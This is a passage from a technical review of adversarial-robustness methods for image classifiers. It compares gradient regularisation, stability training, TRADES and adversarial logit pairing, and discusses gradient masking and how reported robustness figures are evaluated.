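The best ℓ∞ attack on a linear loss is FGSM, so δᵢ is ε times the sign of gᵢ, and each value adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Adding these up gives

max over δ of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖g‖₁

To first order, minimising the worst loss in the ℓ∞ set therefore means minimising the ordinary loss plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. If the loss gradient of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.01 in every coordinate, its ℓ1 norm is 30.72. An attack of size 8/255 then raises the loss by about 0.96, with each pixel value contributing about 0.0003.

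For an ℓ2 attacker, the same argument gives ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm, with δ pointing along the gradient. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the family of penalties from the min-max problem two years before Mądry and colleagues made it the standard formulation. Instead of differentiating the gradient, they trained on the perturbed images x + δ, which has the same effect to first order and takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that when half the loss comes from natural images and half from attacked ones, the weight on the gradient norm is ε/2.

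These derivations produce the plain norm, whereas Ross and Doshi-Velez penalise its square. Finlay and Oberman obtain the square by removing the fixed limit on the size of the attacker's change δ and instead subtracting ‖δ‖₂²/(2c) from the attacker's objective, where c is a constant. If the loss is linear, the best change is c·g. It raises the loss by c‖g‖₂², and the subtracted term is half of that, so the net gain is (c/2)‖g‖₂². The squared penalty puts more weight on images where the loss is steepest, since doubling the gradient quadruples the penalty.

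The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms may matter less than the derivation implies. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with six convolutional layers, using gradient penalties in both norms, one-step adversarial training, and seven-step PGD training. Across these networks, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient was almost exactly proportional to the average ℓ2 norm. The methods also gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. This is good evidence that the first-order argument works for small attacks.

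But the attacks in that experiment were very small, with a perturbation radius of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. A radius of 8/255 is about six times as large. The first-order part of the damage grows in proportion to the radius. The second-order part, which the linear estimate ignores, grows with the square of the radius, so it is about 39 times as large.

### When the linear estimate fails

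The linear estimate can fail badly even for a linear classifier, because the cross-entropy is curved. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the score of the true class minus the score of the other. Suppose m is 5 on the natural image and an allowed attack can lower it by 8. The attack raises the loss from 0.007 to 3.05 and makes the classifier wrong. But the slope of the loss at m = 5 has magnitude 0.0067, so the linear estimate of the rise is only 8 × 0.0067, or about 0.05.

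The gradient still gives the correct attack direction here. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that FGSM finds the exact worst case for a classifier of this kind. But the gradient gives a wrong estimate of how much the attack raises the loss, and the penalty depends on that estimate. A network that is very confident on its training images has small loss gradients there, whether or not it is robust. Large logits can cause this form of gradient masking, so a low penalty is not evidence of robustness.

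The network's slope can also change abruptly as the input changes. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the network's output is made up of linear pieces with different slopes. Gradient regularisation measures the slope only at the natural image. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a rise in the loss that begins some distance away.

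Finlay and Oberman turn these problems into a sufficient condition for robustness. They use a loss with a known threshold, below which the classifier is always right. No attack within ε can succeed if

(threshold − loss at x) > ε · ‖g‖ + ω(ε)

where ‖g‖ is the norm that matches the attack (ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack) and ω(ε) is the largest error that the linear estimate can make within that distance. So a small gradient protects an image only if the loss starts well below the threshold and the surface stays nearly straight. For real networks they could only estimate ω by sampling, which makes the condition a useful guide but not a guarantee.

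They argue that finite differences help with the last requirement, because the penalty then measures some curvature as well as the slope. That is plausible, but the penalty only measures curvature over the distance h, and an attack at 8/255 moves the input about 170 times as far.

### Stability training

In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) studied distortions from ordinary image processing. Saving a photograph as a JPEG, shrinking it to a thumbnail or cropping it slightly can change a network's output even though a person sees the same picture. This is a problem for image search engines that have to recognise near-duplicates, and recognising them was one of the paper's main tests.

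For each training image x, they make a copy x′ by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If p is the prediction on the image and r the prediction on the noisy copy, the loss is

−log p(y) + α · KL(p‖r)

The stability training loss has the same form as the TRADES loss, with α in place of β. Zhang and colleagues note that TRADES searches for a damaging copy of the input, whereas stability training makes its copy by adding noise, without a search.

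The printed formula that Zheng and colleagues call a KL divergence is a cross-entropy between the two predictions, so it also rewards confident predictions. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, use a true divergence.

A simpler approach is to train on the noisy copies with their original labels. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on an image-ranking task, the score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2. They concluded that the noisy images made the original task harder to learn, so they kept those images out of the first term.

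Stability training takes little compute because each update needs predictions for twice as many images but no attack steps. Zheng and colleagues reduced the compute further by training the network normally first, then adding the stability term while adjusting only the final layers. They report that this worked as well as applying the term to the whole network from the start. They searched σ from 0.01 to 0.4 and α from 0.001 to 1.

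Stability training worked as intended, raising accuracy on ImageNet images compressed to JPEG quality 10 from 61.1% to 67.9%. Accuracy on the original images barely changed (77.8% before and 77.9% after). Its designers did not test it against adversarial attacks. In slides for a talk, Zheng (2018) lists stability training under natural perturbations and a separate method, which detects attacked images, under crafted perturbations.

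Laermann and colleagues later applied the stability loss to other kinds of altered copies, including rotated images and FGSM examples. With FGSM copies, the method uses an attack and closely resembles TRADES with a single attack step.

### Why random noise misses what an attack finds

Consider again the image whose loss gradient is 0.01 in all 3,072 coordinates. An attack of size 8/255 raises its loss by about 0.96. Now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each value instead. About half the values move in a direction that raises the loss and half in a direction that lowers it, so most of the effect cancels. The standard deviation of the total change is

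0.01 × 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 0.017

This is about 1/55 of the attack's effect, and 55 is about the square root of 3,072. The noise and the attack both have an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, and nearly a third of the noisy values move further than the attacker is allowed to. Even noise with σ = 0.4, the top of the range that Zheng and colleagues searched, would typically change the loss by only 0.22 if the loss were linear over that distance.

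In general, the ratio between the two effects is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. It is largest when the gradient's coordinates are all equal in size, where it reaches the square root of the number of values. The ratio would be about 44 if the coordinates followed a bell curve, and 1 if only one coordinate were nonzero. The maximum rises with image size and is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet.

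The same square root appears in the distance to the decision boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to reach the boundary, where d is the number of input values. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend this to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is not too curved. For a CIFAR-10 image with an adversarial example at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the noise would need a length of about 28, which is roughly half the full pixel range in every value. A network could therefore pass any reasonable noise test and still fail under an attack too small to notice.

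Fawzi and colleagues also show that even a limited search narrows the gap. If the attacker searches for the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m). On CIFAR-10, searching 1% of the dimensions, or about 31, reduces it from 55 to 10.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this directly on MNIST. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at a radius of 0.25. Training with random noise left the error at 86.2% when each pixel was randomly raised or lowered by 0.25, and at 90.4% when the size of each change, up to 0.25, was also random. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. The noise-trained networks learned from labelled noisy images, so this was not stability training, but the same cancellation applies.

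Noise is not useless, however. The divergence in the stability loss grows with the square of a small change, and squares do not cancel. For small σ, its average over many noise draws is approximately

(σ²/2) · Σⱼ p(j) · ‖∇ log p(j)‖₂²

where the gradients are with respect to the image. Since −log p(j) is the loss the image would have if its label were j, this is the gradient-regularisation penalty averaged over all ten possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Stability training is thus a form of gradient regularisation that never computes an input gradient. Finlay and Oberman cite a related result from 1995, Christopher Bishop's proof that training with Gaussian noise is equivalent to a squared ℓ2 gradient penalty.

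The multiplier can make the penalty too small to have much effect. If the averaged squared gradient is as large as in the example, the penalty at σ = 8/255 is about 0.00015, while an attack on the same image adds 0.96 to the loss. With α at 1 or below, as in the original search, flattening such a gradient barely lowers the training objective, so training is unlikely to reduce natural accuracy in exchange. A much larger α or σ would give the penalty more weight, so the near-zero robust accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured for both methods in 2019, and the better results that followed, may depend on how strongly each penalty was applied.

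## What happened when the methods were first trained on the same network?

In the TRADES paper, Zhang and colleagues trained TRADES and three older methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network, batch size and learning rate, then attacked all the networks in the same way. TRADES reached up to 56.61% robust accuracy, while gradient regularisation and stability training, which don't use an inner attack, scored near zero. Those two methods clearly failed, but the size of the TRADES lead is much less certain.

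### The 2019 experiment

Every method used WRN-34-10, batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1. The perturbation radius was 0.031, and the inner attack, where a method had one, took ten steps of 0.007. Zhang and colleagues tested the networks using PGD-20 with a step size of 0.003, so the attack could reach the edge of the allowed set in eleven steps.

The third older method, from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), trains on a mixture of natural and attacked images, using cross-entropy with the true label for both. This is close to adversarial logit pairing without the pairing penalty.

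The table below also includes two networks that Zhang and colleagues trained for a separate test, one without a defence and one with their own version of Madry training.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.29% | not reported |
| Gradient regularisation | 95.34% | 0% |
| Stability training | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Mixed natural and attacked images | 85.25% | 45.89% |
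| Madry training, published figures | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Madry training, rerun | 85.49% | 47.66% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

### Two networks with no robustness

Under PGD-20, the gradient-regularised network gave no correct answers and the stability-trained network gave 15 out of 10,000. These are the firmest results in the experiment because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. A stronger attack could lower the TRADES score, but it could not show that either of these two networks is robust.

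The failure of stability training was unsurprising, since random noise rarely moves an image in a harmful direction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) had already described stability training as designed only for Gaussian noise. That paper used stability training to support a different defence, which also adds noise at test time, and did not claim that stability training alone resists attacks.

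It is harder to tell how much of the failure came from the settings. Zhang and colleagues do not give the weights of the gradient and stability penalties or the amount of noise. They also describe no search over these values and report no repeated runs for either method.

The original papers had tuned their settings. When Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the weight of the gradient penalty, they ruled out any value that left the network less than 97% as accurate on natural images. Zheng and colleagues searched over the learning rate, the noise and the penalty weight. The highest learning rate they tried was 0.1, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for every method.

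The natural accuracies suggest that the gradient penalty was weak. The gradient-regularised network classified five more test images correctly than the undefended one, whereas every network in the table with substantial robustness lost at least 6.6 points of natural accuracy. If the 97% rule is measured against the undefended network, it would have allowed a drop to about 92.4%, so there was probably room for a larger penalty. This evidence is weak, because Ross and Doshi-Velez also usually saw no significant change in natural accuracy, although they worked with simpler images.

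The TRADES results themselves show how much the strength of a penalty can matter. In a separate experiment with ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues varied β and measured these accuracies:

| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

TRADES would have looked like a poor defence at β = 0.1. The main comparison used two values of β for TRADES, chosen after this experiment, but only one unstated strength for each older method. Gradient regularisation and stability training gave no robustness at the strengths used, though heavier penalties might have done better.

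### A baseline with a new attack

The mixed-image method had no resistance to PGD until it was modified. Kurakin and colleagues had developed it on ImageNet with a one-step attack. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked copies and gave each copy a weight of 0.3, so the attacked images made up about 23% of the total weight in the loss.

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network that resisted one-step attacks well but had almost no defence against iterative ones. At a radius of 8/255, it classified 74.5% of images correctly under a one-step attack and 3.0% under an iterative one. An undefended network scored 1.8% under the same iterative attack. They also tried training on iterative attacks, but found no benefit and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

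Zhang and colleagues also found that the one-step version could not withstand PGD on CIFAR-10, so they replaced its inner attack with the ten-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy. The 45.89% in the table therefore comes from combining the 2016 loss with a stronger attack, which makes it a poor measure of the original method but a much better baseline for TRADES.

The mixed loss and TRADES are the closest comparison in the experiment. Both compute the cross-entropy on natural images and add a second term for attacked images, with the same number and size of attack steps. The second term in the mixed loss compares the prediction on the attacked image with the label, whereas TRADES compares it with the prediction on the natural image, so the two inner attacks increase different losses.

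At β = 1, TRADES had 3.4 points more natural accuracy and 3.3 points more robust accuracy than the mixed loss. At β = 6, its natural accuracy was almost the same as the mixed loss's, and its robust accuracy was 10.7 points higher.

Zhang and colleagues do not say how heavily they weighted the attacked images in the mixed loss, but a different weight would probably not have closed the gap at β = 6. As that weight grows, the mixed loss approaches Madry training, which reached only 47.66% in their run.

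The mixed loss scored slightly below the Madry rerun on natural images as well as attacked ones, even though including natural images in training should help natural accuracy. The difference in natural accuracy is only 24 images, which could easily be chance, and there are no repeated runs to check this.

### Where the Madry figures came from

In their main table, Zhang and colleagues compare TRADES with a Madry network that scored 87.30% on natural images and 47.04% under PGD-20. They do not appear to have trained this network themselves, because the only Madry model their appendix lists among those they trained is for MNIST. They refer to Athalye and colleagues for most of the other published defences, but that paper reports the Madry result only as 47% and gives no natural accuracy.

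The more precise figure matches one from Mądry's own group, which released a CIFAR-10 network in 2017 and invited other researchers to attack it. The contest page, *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), lists an accuracy of 47.04% under PGD-20, dated December 2017. The contest's perturbation limit was 8/255, slightly larger than 0.031. Zhang and colleagues probably copied the figure, because a new test at the smaller limit would have matched it only if the network classified exactly 4,704 of the 10,000 images correctly.

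The natural accuracy may belong to a different network. It matches that of the network in Mądry and colleagues' original paper, but that network scored only 45.8% under PGD-20. RobustBench lists the group's model at 87.14% natural accuracy. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison, but it also suggests that this row was not part of the controlled experiment. The network's training also differed from that of TRADES in length and number of attack steps.

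Zhang and colleagues trained their own Madry network on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture as their TRADES network. They used it to test transferred attacks and reported its white-box score only in the appendix. The Madry network reached 85.49% natural accuracy and 47.66% robust accuracy.

Using the rerun as the baseline reduces TRADES's lead in robust accuracy at β = 6 from 9.6 points to 9.0, and its loss in natural accuracy from 2.4 points to 0.6. Overall, TRADES looks slightly better against the rerun than against the published figures, so the choice of baseline did not create its advantage. But Zhang and colleagues do not specify the schedule or the number of attack steps for the rerun, so it is unclear how well they matched it to TRADES.

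### How large was the TRADES lead?

A lead of nine points is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a single score is about half a point. The lead at β = 1 is less certain, at 1.5 points over the Madry rerun. Retraining the same network can also change its score, and the main comparison has no repeated runs. Only the ResNet-18 experiment has error ranges, from 0.07 to 1.17 points for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

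The training schedule is a more serious concern. According to Pang and colleagues, the TRADES code stops training one epoch after cutting the learning rate, although the paper gives a length of 100 epochs. When Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) reran TRADES for longer in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and then fell to 49.4% by the end. The stopping point therefore changed the result by 6.5 points, nearly three quarters of the lead over the Madry rerun. Zhang and colleagues say that the three older methods had the same set-up as TRADES, but they mention neither early stopping nor weight decay.

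Their tests with transferred attacks add less support for TRADES than the scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues used the TRADES network with β = 1 and their Madry rerun:

| Network under attack | Natural accuracy | Attack from an undefended network | Attack from the other defended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry rerun | 85.49% | 84.39% | 66.00% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 87.60% | 70.14% |

On adversarial images made using an undefended network, the TRADES network was 3.2 points more accurate than the Madry network, but it was already 3.15 points more accurate on natural images. The attack lowered both networks' accuracy by about one point. When each defended network was tested on adversarial images made using the other, accuracy fell by 18.5 points for TRADES and 19.5 for Madry. So most of the TRADES lead in these tests reflects its higher natural accuracy.

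On MNIST, TRADES had almost no lead over Madry training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network with both methods at a radius of 0.3, and tested each version with 40 steps of PGD. TRADES scored 96.07% and Madry training 96.01%, a difference of six images. MNIST is a much easier dataset and leaves less room for improvement, so this does not contradict the CIFAR-10 result. But it shows that the advantage of TRADES varied even within the paper that introduced it.

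### The released model under stronger attacks

The TRADES score also depended on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with several other attacks, none of which lowered accuracy more than PGD. The C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack left the β = 1 network with 84.03% accuracy and the β = 6 network with 81.24%, whereas the β = 6 network was the more accurate one under PGD. The C&W attack was so weak that it barely lowered accuracy, so the network with the higher natural accuracy scored higher.

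The first sign that 56.61% was too high came from better attacks, not longer ones. Zhang and colleagues released the β = 6 network and kept a public list of attacks on it:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |
| Strongest listed attack (December 2020) | 52.92% |

Running PGD for fifty times as many steps broke only 18 more images. AutoAttack broke another 335. The strongest attack on the list broke only 16 more than AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy could still be lower, but several groups had tried to lower the measured figure and made little further progress.

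AutoAttack also lowered the score of the Mądry group's released network by three points, so the TRADES lead shrank only from 9.6 points to 9.0. Gradient masking that PGD-20 did not detect is therefore not a good explanation for that lead.

According to RobustBench, the TRADES result also uses a slightly smaller test radius, 0.031 instead of 8/255. If the network's accuracy falls at a steady rate as the radius grows, this changes the result by about 0.4 points. Correcting for it would slightly reduce the gap without changing the order.

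### Logit pairing was missing

Zhang and colleagues argue that the TRADES penalty has stronger theoretical support than the one in adversarial logit pairing, but they do not include logit pairing in the experiment.

Testing that argument would have required training a network with each penalty, using the same inner attack and tuning each penalty's weight. The mixed-image baseline is close to logit pairing without the penalty, so it gives a starting point. But the 2019 results include no network trained with the logit-pairing penalty, so they cannot show whether a divergence between predictions works better than a distance between logits.

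## Why did the reported gains of logit pairing disappear, and can the same happen to TRADES?

In 2018, an ImageNet classifier trained with adversarial logit pairing appeared to be seven times as accurate under attack as one trained adversarially without the pairing penalty. Later that year, a longer attack cut the accuracy of a released model to below 1%. TRADES also penalises differences between predictions on natural and attacked images, and its robustness scores collapse in a similar way under some training settings.

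### The ImageNet claim

Kannan and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 network on ImageNet with a perturbation radius of 16/255. Its accuracy under attack was 3.9% when they trained on a mixture of natural and attacked images without pairing, and 27.9% when they added the pairing penalty. Accuracy under attack rose less on smaller datasets, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN.

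The ImageNet figures are the lowest accuracies across eight attacks, but these attacks were short, with at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. A run that started at the original image needed at least eight of those steps to reach the edge of the allowed set.

All the attacks were also targeted: they pushed the network towards one chosen wrong class. Kannan and colleagues followed earlier advice to use targeted attacks because ImageNet contains many similar classes, such as related dog breeds, and confusing two of them is not a very meaningful failure. But a network that resists targeted attacks may still fail against untargeted ones, which succeed if they cause any wrong answer.

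### What a longer attack found

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a model from the official code release. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the accompanying evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy substantially. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

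Under an attack at the same radius of 16/255, with a random target class for each image, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly. The attack produced the target class in 98.6% of cases. When any wrong class counted as a success for the attack, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

To see why the shorter attacks had failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random pattern of signs. Around some images, the logit-paired model's loss was lower and bumpier than an undefended model's. PGD therefore needed more steps to succeed, but at 16/255 both models ended with roughly zero accuracy. This is gradient masking, because the penalty made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

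The result does not directly refute the 27.9%. In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. In addition, the released model was trained with cross-entropy on natural images only, plus the pairing penalty, whereas the paper mainly recommends training on attacked images as well.

The released logit-pairing model is more similar to TRADES than the published method is, because the released model and TRADES both apply the cross-entropy to natural images only.

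### Three kinds of pairing, tested separately

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) filled much of this gap in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained networks with clean logit pairing, logit squeezing and adversarial logit pairing, combining the last with different amounts of adversarial training. They then attacked the networks with PGD, searching over its step size and number of steps and restarting it many times.

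On MNIST, the logit-squeezed network had 70.6% accuracy under a standard PGD attack with 40 small steps, 39.0% with 200 larger steps, and 5.0% with 10,000 restarts. Accuracy with clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% to 4.1% in the same tests. The strongest attack needed up to two million gradient computations per image, which helps explain why routine evaluations missed the problem.

Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the final loss of each restart on the network trained with clean pairing. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above 2.30. A loss above 2.30 means that the true class has a probability below 0.1, so with ten classes, some other class must score higher.

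Their CIFAR-10 experiment used a small ResNet and a radius of 16/255, twice the usual one, so all the scores are low:

| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Natural images with adversarial pairing | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
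| Half natural, half attacked images | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same mixture with adversarial pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Madry training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Madry training with adversarial pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Under the ten-step attack, logit squeezing had the best score in the table, 11 points above Madry training. Under the strongest attack, logit squeezing had almost no robustness and clean logit pairing had none.

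Adversarial logit pairing did better. It raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 3.2 points and lowered natural accuracy by 3.4 when added to training on the mixture of natural and attacked images. When added to Madry training, it gained 3.0 points under the short attack but lost 0.3 under the strongest. Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images, so each of these low scores has a standard error of up to about one point. The 3.2-point gain is therefore probably real for these networks, but the 0.3-point loss could easily be chance.

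The MNIST results follow the same pattern. Logit pairing improved accuracy under the standard attack when added to either the mixture or Madry training. Under the strongest attack, it raised the mixture's accuracy by only 1.7 points and lowered Madry training's by 2.3 points.

Mosbach and colleagues tested another model released by Kannan and colleagues, this one for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues also trained their own networks with targeted attacks, and pairing raised robust accuracy on the mixture from 9.4% to 13.5%. Using untargeted attacks instead, without pairing, raised it to 17.9%. The choice of inner attack therefore mattered more than the penalty, as Engstrom and colleagues had suspected.

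Mosbach and colleagues say that some of the remaining gains could come from a distorted loss surface that still hinders the attack, rather than from robustness.

### Logit pairing, Madry training and TRADES on one network

The 2019 TRADES experiment did not include logit pairing. In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained all three methods on CIFAR-10 as baselines for their own technique. Every network was a WRN-34-10 trained for 100 epochs with a batch size of 128, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a ten-step inner attack. They set the pairing weight to 0.5 and the TRADES weight β to 6, and followed Engstrom and colleagues' advice to use an untargeted inner attack for logit pairing.

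| Loss | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-500 | Feature attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry training | 86.75% | 53.97% | 51.63% | 52.38% | 51.23% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 87.18% | 52.29% | 50.13% | 49.55% | 50.54% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 56.48% | 54.84% | 55.09% | 53.58% |

The feature attack targets the network's internal features instead of its final outputs. Logit pairing scored 0.7 to 2.8 points below Madry training under all four attacks. TRADES scored 3.0 to 5.5 points above logit pairing, but its natural accuracy was 2.6 points lower.

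This is the most direct comparison of the three losses, and it gives no sign that logit pairing improves on Madry training. But it uses a single pairing weight and reports no error ranges for the scores. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because TRADES and logit pairing also differ in their inner attacks and cross-entropy terms.

In an earlier comparison on MNIST, Kannan and colleagues found that logit pairing consistently did better than virtual adversarial training, whichever way round they took the KL divergence. Virtual adversarial training is a method for learning from unlabelled images that, like TRADES, uses an attack to raise the divergence and then penalises it. They suggested that the divergence may give gradients that are too small, or that it may help to penalise an equal shift in all the logits, which the divergence ignores. They used the same kind of standard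 PGD attack that later gave inflated robustness figures for logit squeezing on MNIST, so the ranking might not hold under a stronger attack.

The technique Pang and colleagues proposed shows how easily PGD-20 can exaggerate a gain. It fixes the lengths of the network's final features and weights, so that only the angles between them affect the prediction. Under PGD-20, it added about 5.4 points to Madry training and logit pairing, and 5.5 to TRADES. Taking each network's lowest score under any attack in the table, Madry training gains only 1.7 points, while logit pairing and TRADES score slightly lower with the technique than without it.

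### Two TRADES runs that differ only in their random seed

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) asked whether TRADES's similarity to logit pairing makes it fail in the same way. Most of their experiments use ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. They trained for 200 epochs at a radius of 8/255 and kept the model from the epoch with the best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images.

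With β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, two runs with different random seeds gave these results:

| Run | Natural accuracy | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network has higher natural accuracy and higher PGD-10 accuracy than the regular one, but it is only half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack succeeded on far more images than PGD did, even though it uses no gradients, which is clear evidence of gradient masking. Choosing between the two networks by PGD-10 accuracy would therefore select the less robust one.

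Li and colleagues then repeated the training with ten seeds for each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, the numbers of unstable runs out of ten were:

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

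The learning rate also mattered. At β = 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1, but none were at 0.01. At β = 1, every run was unstable at all three learning rates. At β = 6, one run in ten was unstable at each of the two higher rates, and none were at 0.01.

These runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual. In a further test, Li and colleagues cut it by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150, with a batch size of 256. None of the three runs at β = 3 was then unstable. If the true rate were still seven in ten, three stable runs in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, so the schedule probably helped. It did not help at β = 1, where all three runs were unstable:

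| β, with learning-rate cuts | Natural accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

The β = 1 networks have hardly any robustness under AutoAttack, even though the PGD-10 scores are within one point of each other. Judged by PGD-10 alone, β = 1 would seem to add seven points of natural accuracy over β = 6 with almost no loss of robustness.

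### Why TRADES may mask its gradients

A network can lower the TRADES penalty either by becoming robust or by making the loss surface so rugged that the attack no longer finds a damaging image.

Li and colleagues argue that unstable runs take the second route. Part of their evidence is that the gap between accuracy on natural training images and on attacked ones suddenly shrank when masking began. In some epochs the network did better on the attacked images, which shows that the attack had stopped working.

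They also tracked the size of the weight gradients in each batch. In one run, masking began in epoch 102, when the gradient of the divergence term spiked in several batches while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. This links masking to the divergence penalty, but does not prove whether the spikes or the masking came first.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues kept the TRADES loss for the weight update but replaced its inner attack with ordinary PGD on the true label. The difference between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy then averaged 4.2 points, about the same as in regular runs and far below the 14.7 points in unstable ones. Natural accuracy fell by about three points.

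So the label-free attack contributes to masking in TRADES. It can't fully explain masking in general, because logit pairing uses the label in its attack and can still distort the loss surface. Clean pairing and logit squeezing do so without any inner attack.

### A diagnostic and a remedy

To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It measures how much further the loss could rise from the point where an attack stopped, if the loss were linear from there. Let xₖ be the attack's final image and g the gradient of the cross-entropy at that image. For an ℓ∞ limit,

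FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − Σᵢ (xₖ,ᵢ − xᵢ) · gᵢ

The first term is the largest possible increase in loss from the original image if the loss were linear, and the second is the part of that increase the attack has achieved. A value of zero means the attack can make no further progress by following the gradient.

Suppose the gradient is 0.01 in all 3,072 coordinates and ε is 8/255, so the first term is 0.96. If the attack has moved every coordinate to the edge in the direction of the gradient, the second term is also 0.96 and the FOSC is zero. If a quarter of the coordinates are at the wrong edge, the second term is 0.48, and so is the FOSC. On a rugged surface the gradient keeps changing direction, so PGD often ends with some coordinates at the wrong edge.

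The FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it can miss masking caused by very large logits, which flatten the loss instead of roughening it. A low value shows that PGD has converged, but the network may still be vulnerable to an attack that uses another loss or no gradients.

In unstable runs the FOSC rose sharply while PGD-10 accuracy, the usual validation score, barely moved, so the instability was visible only in the FOSC. In some runs the FOSC later dropped back to almost zero without any intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. They think a difficult batch causes a large weight update that moves the network out of the rugged region.

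Their remedy tries to trigger the same process:

1. After each epoch, compute the FOSC on validation images.
2. If it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. With a batch size of 256, an epoch has about 195 batches.
3. Never select a network from an epoch in which the FOSC was above the threshold.

On the seeds that had produced unstable runs, the remedy lowered average PGD-10 accuracy from 27.6% to 24.5% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%. The repaired networks were about as robust as those that had never become unstable, which averaged 24.4% and 20.1%.

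Adversarial weight perturbation, a more general technique, trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, which usually gives a smoother loss surface. But when Li and colleagues added it to TRADES at β = 3, all ten runs were unstable, compared with seven of ten without it.

### Does this undermine the CIFAR-10 results?

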